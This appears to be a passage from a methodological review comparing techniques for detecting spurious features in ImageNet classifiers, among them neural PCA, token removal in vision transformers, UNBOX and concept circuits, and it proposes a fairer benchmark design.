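| Judges | majority of five paid workers | one researcher, and a second who checked the marked ones |
| What counted as spurious | heatmaps mostly off the object | heatmaps mostly off the object, and a generated image that mainly shows something else |
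| Total | 630 in 357 classes | 322 in 233 classes |

The workers called 12.6% of 5,000 neural features spurious, while the researchers accepted only 3.2% of neural PCA's 10,000 directions. Neural PCA had twice as many candidates but a lower total, probably in large part because its criterion was stricter. For the class "dog sled", a heatmap centred on the snow was enough for the workers to call a feature spurious. The researchers would also have required the image generated from plain grey to show mostly snow and no sled. Neuhaus and colleagues don't find their lower total surprising, because they were looking only for harmful features.

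The two lists also cover different classes. The search with neural features had reported nothing spurious for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including hummingbird, koala and freight car. At most 187 of neural PCA's 233 classes can therefore be on both lists, so at least 170 classes are only on the neural features list. Each method evidently missed things the other reported, or the judges disagreed about what to report.

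Singla and Feizi's neural features missed spurious features that their own robust network relies on. Neuhaus and colleagues tested that network on Spurious ImageNet and found that it, too, relies on feeders for hummingbird, leaves for koala and graffiti for freight car. They leave open whether the features that only Singla and Feizi's method found are harmful. Collecting photographs of those features without the object would answer that.

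### The comparison on one network

Neuhaus and colleagues ran neural PCA on Singla and Feizi's network, so that both methods used the same network, and compared its top five directions with the top five neural features in every class. For the hummingbird, one of the PCA directions responded to the feeder, but none of the neural features did. They all responded to similar photographs of the bird.

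They then measured how much the five candidates in a class repeat one another. They represented each candidate by the five training photographs that activated it most. For each photograph, they measured the distance to the most similar photograph among the top five of each of the other four candidates, which gives 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 distances per class, or 100,000 for all of ImageNet. With all three similarity measures, the distances were generally larger for neural PCA, so its candidates were more varied. They caution that these measures were built to recognise copies or slightly altered pictures, and may mean little for photographs that are very different.

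Counting identical photographs avoids that difficulty. Two candidates can share up to five photographs, and five candidates form ten pairs, so a class can have at most 50 matches. The table shows the three classes with the most matches for each method.

| Class | Matches among neural features | Matches among neural PCA directions |
|---|---|---|
| Badger | 28 | 0 |
| King snake | 24 | 1 |
| Groom | 24 | 1 |
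| Lumbermill | 0 | 10 |
| Barbershop | 6 | 8 |
| English foxhound | 1 | 5 |

Three of the five neural features reviewed for "badger" had exactly the same five photographs, so a reviewer sees only about three different things and misses any spurious feature ranked sixth. Neural PCA avoids most of this repetition because its directions are at right angles to one another, but for "lumbermill", two pairs of directions still showed largely the same tree trunks and planks.

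The results for "groom" also cast doubt on the total of 630. Four of its five neural features had nearly the same photographs and similar heatmaps, yet the workers labelled three of them spurious and one core. Three of the four votes were 3 to 2. The three features labelled spurious count separately toward the total, although they seem to be the same feature. Neural PCA's directions for "groom" responded to three different things: the bride, the ceiling and its lights, and trees or bushes.

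This is good evidence that neural PCA gives a reviewer more variety for the same number of candidates, but weaker evidence that it finds more spurious features. Neuhaus and colleagues say that it does, even under Singla and Feizi's looser criterion, but they give examples and no total. A computer counted the matching photographs, and the researchers interpreted the examples themselves. The claim would be much stronger if outside judges had assessed the candidates without knowing which method produced each one.

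### Searching through mistakes or through patches

Barlow, the earlier method, looks for features linked to a network's mistakes, so its results can't be placed on the same scale. A low count could mean that a network has few spurious features or that its spurious features usually help it answer correctly.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, take a different approach that also works on correctly classified photographs. A common vision transformer, ViT-B/16, cuts a photograph into 196 square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Unlike a convolutional network, it can process a photograph with a token missing. The method removes one token at a time and records how far the probability of the correct class falls:

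influence of patch k = probability with all patches − probability without patch k

Nothing takes the place of the missing patch, so the method avoids the grey areas that complicate other removal tests. It then compares the patches inside the object's bounding box with those outside:

average index = average influence outside the box / average influence inside

maximum index = largest influence outside the box / largest influence inside

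Kang and colleagues take a value above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation. The maximum index can detect a small, strong cue that the average index can miss. For example, if the most influential patch outside the box is part of a watermark and lowers the probability by 6 points, while the most influential patch inside lowers it by 4, the maximum index is 1.5. If the average influence is 0.2 points outside and 1 point inside, the average index is only 0.2.

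The method requires access to the network, the correct label and a bounding box, and it runs the network 197 times per photograph. The researchers considered heatmaps and the transformer's own attention maps as other ways to locate influential patches. They applied the method to three versions of ViT-B/16: one trained with labels and two (DINO and MAE) first trained without them. They left out 11,221 validation photographs whose bounding boxes covered almost the whole image. All three networks classified 26,317 of the rest correctly, and at least one misclassified the other 12,458.

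### Small boxes and large scores

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* reports the mean of the maximum index by the size of the box:

| Patches in the box | Labels only: all correct | Labels only: some wrong | DINO: all correct | DINO: some wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 0.88 | 1.63 | 0.64 | 1.47 |
| 41–80 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 81–120 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
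| 121–160 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The paper concludes that correctly classified photographs generally have lower scores at every box size. That is true of DINO, but MAE and the network trained only with labels had higher scores on correctly classified photographs when the box was large.

The maximum index also rises for small objects partly by chance. Suppose each of the 196 patches were equally likely to be the most influential, regardless of position. The most influential patch would then lie outside a box of 40 patches 80% of the time (156 in 196), and outside a box of 140 patches 29% of the time. A fixed threshold of 1 therefore means something different for a hockey puck than for a bus. The averages of 0.88 and 0.64 for the smallest boxes suggest that the networks concentrate on the object more than they would by chance. On the same photographs, the average index was instead lowest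 for small objects.

Among correctly classified photographs, the space bar, the puck and the ping-pong ball had the three highest class scores in all three networks, all between 2.5 and 5. Two of these classes belong to Hard ImageNet, as do the balance beam, the volleyball and the miniskirt, which were in the top ten for at least one network. This agreement between very different methods is encouraging, but these objects all tend to be small or thin. Comparing each class with others whose bounding boxes are equally small would show whether size alone could explain the agreement.

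Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the bounding box causes other errors. In one photograph of rapeseed, the box covers a few plants, and in another it covers the whole field. The plants outside the first box are still rapeseed, so a model that uses them isn't relying on a spurious correlation.

Removing one patch at a time can also miss a large background. If water fills 80 patches, removing one leaves 79, and the probability may hardly change. Salient ImageNet's test with noise on a duck's head had the same problem. Token removal therefore suits compact cues, such as the watermarks it found in several photographs, better than large backgrounds such as lakes or lawns.

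### Searching with output probabilities alone

The methods above all need access to the network. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, describe one that needs only the probabilities a classifier returns, so it could examine a commercial service whose owner reveals nothing else. For each class, it works as follows:

1. An image generator draws a picture from a short description, starting with "a picture of a random object".
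2. The classifier returns its probability for the class under study.
3. The method compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones and with a target value. It turns the result into a written instruction, such as to continue with small adjustments or to try a different subject.
4. One language model suggests changes to the description, and another rewrites it in at most 20 words.
5. If a description scores well, the method tests its meaningful words one by one, generating a picture from each, and keeps the five words with the highest probabilities.

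The loop ends when the classifier has predicted the class for ten generated pictures in a row, or after 1,000 steps. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so a difficult class can take more than four hours. If all 1,000 classes ran to the limit, the search would last about 174 days.

Carnemolla and colleagues compared UNBOX with CLIPDissect, WWW and DEXTER on 30 ImageNet classes, half of which have spurious features according to Salient ImageNet. CLIPDissect and WWW describe a network's units in words and need its weights and a set of images, while DEXTER needs only the weights. The table shows how closely each method's words matched the class name and validation photographs of the class.

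| Method | Class name, ResNet-50 | Class name, ViT-B/16 | Photographs, ResNet-50 | Photographs, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| WWW | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| DEXTER | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| UNBOX | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Random words | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

UNBOX does well for a method with so little access, although its lead over WWW on ResNet-50's class names is smaller than the variation between its own runs (0.09). But these scores don't measure the detection of spurious features, and the class-name score penalises it. If a classifier recognises hummingbirds by feeders, a method that correctly returns "feeder" scores lower than one that returns "hummingbird". Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may reflect a real bias in the classifier.

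A third test compares the words with captions of training photographs. Words for surroundings, such as "water" and "grass", earn some credit because captions mention them. However, the test measures what appears in the photographs, which may differ from what the classifier uses.

The evidence on spurious features consists of examples. For ResNet-50, the class "snorkel" responded to water, waves and sea animals, and "daisy" to background vegetation. For ViT-B/16, "space bar" responded to scenes of typing and "library" to classrooms. UNBOX worked less well on "howler monkey", probably because dense foliage is hard to describe precisely enough to change the class probability.

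The researchers' tables give one average over all 30 classes, of which 15 have known spurious features and 15 don't. They could have run a more useful test by counting how often UNBOX named a spurious feature in each group.

### Concept circuits

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) train a second network to reproduce some of a vision transformer's calculations using a large set of "concepts", only a few of which are active at a time. People can often recognise what a concept stands for from the photographs that activate it most. The second network's weights show how strongly one concept feeds into another, and the researchers call a map of these connections a concept circuit.

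To find spurious features for a class, they start from a concept that strongly influences the class score. For every concept that feeds into it, they look at the weight of the connection and at how often the two are active together in photographs of the class. These photographs come from ImageNet and two other datasets. They sort the concepts into three groups:

| Weight | Active together | Interpretation |
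|---|---|---|
| High | often | causal |
| High | rarely | spurious |
| Low | often | not used to identify the class |

In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, this procedure found graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird". Both match features that Neuhaus and colleagues had published. The paper shows no other classes for this task and doesn't compare the features found with those from a competing method.

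The criterion is questionable because a spurious feature can appear in almost every photograph of a class. If nearly every duck is on water, the water concept will have a high weight and will usually be active, so the method will label it causal. Photographs from other datasets help only if their ducks are more often on land. The method could also label a real part of the object spurious if it is often hidden, such as the feet of a swimming duck.

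The paper also warns that two unrelated concepts can have a large weight between them just because they share a pathway through the network, even if they are rarely active together. When drawing circuits, it therefore multiplies each weight by how often the two concepts occur together. But it also treats a large weight between concepts that rarely occur together as a sign of a spurious feature, so some candidates may be by-products of the method.

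In an experiment on 50 random classes, neutralising the ten concepts with the highest adjusted weights lowered the ViT's accuracy from 70% to 44%. Choosing the ten by raw weights lowered it only to 60%, and choosing them at random lowered it to 66%. The adjusted weights therefore find concepts that affect the network's predictions, but the experiment doesn't test whether the concepts labelled spurious are spurious.

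Chen and colleagues describe the discovery as automatic and say that, to their knowledge, their work is the first to aim to find spurious correlations without domain knowledge. Their method produces a shortlist automatically, but they acknowledge in their limitations that a person still has to look at the photographs and decide what a concept means, such as graffiti. SpRAy and neural PCA also produce a shortlist without a person specifying what to look for.

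### The published results side by side

The table includes SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps, and SpurLens, which compares a multimodal model's answers about photographs with and without a suspected feature.

| Method | Model | Classes | Judge | Criterion | Number reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural features | robust ResNet-50 | 1,000 | five paid workers | heatmap mostly off the object | 630 features in 357 classes |
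| Neural PCA | another robust ResNet-50 | 1,000 | two people | generated image mainly shows something else | 322 features in 233 classes |
| SpRAy | VGG-16 | 103 judged by eye | the researchers | suspicious element shared by a cluster | examples |
| SpurLens | five multimodal models | 100 | no person judges each feature | largest difference in "yes" answers | one feature per class and model |
| Token removal | three ViT-B/16s | 1,000 | bounding boxes | more influence outside the box than inside | scores, with no list of features |
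| UNBOX | ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 | 30 | the researchers | word or picture raises the class probability | examples |
| Concept circuits | ViT-B/16 | 2 shown | the researchers | high weight, rarely active together | examples in both classes |

No two rows use the same combination of model, judge and criterion, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods. Some of the numbers also follow from a method's design. SpurLens selects the feature with the largest difference in every class, however small that difference is, so its total doesn't measure how many features are real.

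### What rediscovery proves

Finding the feeder and the graffiti shows that a new method can detect a strong, well-documented feature. This is a sensible first check, since a method that failed it would be hard to trust. But the two examples are little evidence of what the method would find in the other 998 classes. The feeder and graffiti classes were probably chosen because the answer was known, and MaungMaung and colleagues had already shown that graffiti misleads a ViT-B/16.

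The result is also stronger when the shortlist is shorter. If graffiti ranks first among thousands of concepts, luck is an unlikely explanation, but finding it among 200 candidates is much less impressive when the researchers are looking for it.

What we would really like to know is a method's recall, the share of all true spurious features that it finds:

recall = true features found / all true features

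A detection method's recall on ImageNet is unknown because nobody knows how many harmful features a network has in total. If a network has 400, a method that finds 300 has a recall of 75%, but if it has 3,000, the same method has a recall of 10%. Using the number of published features as the total measures agreement with earlier methods instead. A new method could find a hundred real features that neural PCA missed and still get a low score.

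Ecologists can estimate an unknown total from two incomplete counts, but the same calculation would probably underestimate the number of features here. Suppose one method finds 40 features, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The first method found 20 of the second's 50 features, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all features, the total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. This works only if the two methods find features independently of each other. In practice, both are likely to find the large, common features and miss the faint or rare ones, so the lists overlap more than independent lists would, which lowers the estimate.

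Methods that use language models may suggest published spurious features much more readily than equally harmful ones that nobody has written about. GPT-4 proposes the features that SpurLens tests, and language models write the descriptions for UNBOX. The training data for these models may include the papers about feeders and graffiti. Even if it doesn't, it includes other text that links hummingbirds to feeders. Neither the SpurLens paper nor the UNBOX paper tests this inference. Both methods check each suggestion against the responses of the model being tested, so the bias wouldn't make their discoveries false. But success on famous examples may overstate how well these methods find obscure ones, such as the watermark on the cartons.

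### Tests with a planted feature

Without a list of which images contain a spurious feature, researchers can plant a feature themselves, as Anders and colleagues did by adding a grey patch to airplane images and colour to digits. They knew which images had the feature, so they could tell when a detection method missed it. They could not have done this with examples from ImageNet.

Neuhaus and colleagues, discussing two papers by Adebayo and colleagues, say that heatmaps and similar explanations have a mixed record at finding spurious features. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites the later paper, from 2022, for the point that explanations can fail when the artefact is invisible or the tester doesn't know about it beforehand. This matters for methods such as SpRAy and neural PCA, where a person has to recognise the problem in a set of pictures, which is easier if they already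 suspect it.

Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, is the most common test with a planted spurious correlation, but some uses of it provide little evidence about detection. Chen and colleagues raised a CLIP model's accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 71% by comparing its concept circuits for pictures with land and water backgrounds and neutralising the concepts that differed. This tests mitigation rather than detection, because they had to know beforehand that the background was the problem.

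UNBOX's test comes closer. Starting from "a picture of a bird", it returned "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds, without any background labels. Carnemolla and colleagues then used the words to sort the training pictures into groups and retrained the network with Group DRO, which concentrates on the worst group:

| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
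| None (standard training) | 62.6% |
| UNBOX | 88.6% |
| True labels | 89.9% |
| DEXTER | 90.5% |
| B2T, which extracts keywords from captions | 90.7% |
| LADDER, which uses a language model | 92.4% |

Three detection methods scored higher than the true labels, even though no method can identify the groups better than those labels do, so the score evidently also depends on other parts of the procedure, such as how the network is retrained. The score shows that UNBOX's words were good enough to be useful, but a difference of a few points doesn't show which method detects the background better. The final step also needs the training pictures, which the user of a commercial service wouldn't have.

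The study by Parent and colleagues is a better model for a direct comparison, though it covers image search and doesn't use ImageNet. Their method captions every picture in a set, lists the things the captions mention, and compares how often each appears in the model's top search results with how often it appears in the whole set. They tested it on planted features, including Waterbirds and pictures turned grey, and on natural ones. They also ran four rival methods on the same data and scored them the same way. The score measures how well the things a method finds predict which pictures the model ranks highly. Their method averaged 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and beat all four rivals.

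They also worked out what happens when the captions are wrong. Suppose a caption mentions a smile in 80% of the pictures that have one and in 10% of those that don't. Then:

observed difference = (0.8 − 0.1) × true difference

If smiles are really 10 points more common in the top results, the captions will show a difference of 7 points on average, because caption errors shrink the difference but don't reverse it. This holds only if the captions are equally accurate for the top results and for the rest, which may not be true if the top results are clearer pictures.

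Parent and colleagues repeated their search on a second collection of faces to test whether their findings held beyond one dataset. Of the 15 associations they could check, 14 had the same direction in both datasets. ImageNet researchers could easily guard against chance findings in the same way by splitting the photographs in two.

Planted features are often simpler than natural ones, so a method that finds a grey patch may still miss a riverbank. They also measure recall better than false alarms, because when a method reports a feature that nobody planted in a set of real photographs, it may have found a spurious feature that was already there.

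### A fairer comparison

A fair comparison would combine planted features with natural ones and correct the faults in the studies above:

1. **Run every method on the same networks.** The totals of 630 and 322 came from different ones. Neural PCA's generated images need a robust network and token removal needs a transformer, so a robust vision transformer would suit both. An ordinary network should be included where possible, since people rarely use robust ones in practice.
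2. **Give every method the same number of candidates per class, and merge duplicates before counting.** Neural PCA had ten candidates and the neural features had five, and one feature of "groom" seems to have counted three times.
3. **Use the same judges and the same written criterion, and hide which method produced each candidate.** The judges should also see some randomly chosen candidates, to show how often they call something spurious by mistake. The 3-to-2 votes on "groom" suggest that such mistakes are common.
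4. **Confirm each feature on photographs that played no part in finding it.** People should collect them without using any method's scores. Spurious ImageNet contains only features that neural PCA found, and SpurLens chose its features and measured their effects on the same photographs.
5. **Compare objects of similar size.** Token removal's maximum index rises for small boxes even when a network ignores position.
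6. **Plant features that no language model could guess.** An arbitrary symbol paired with a random class would work, because neither common knowledge nor published papers connect the two. The symbols should vary in size, position and frequency, since SpRAy finds a fixed watermark much more easily than something that moves.
7. **Report the results for every class, including those where a method found nothing.** Two successful examples can't show how often concept circuits fail, and an average over 30 classes hides whether UNBOX did better on the 15 with known spurious features.
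8. **State what access each method needs and what it costs.** UNBOX may find fewer features than neural PCA and still be the only option for a commercial service. Its search can take hours per class, while a person needed about 45 seconds per class to review neural PCA's candidates.
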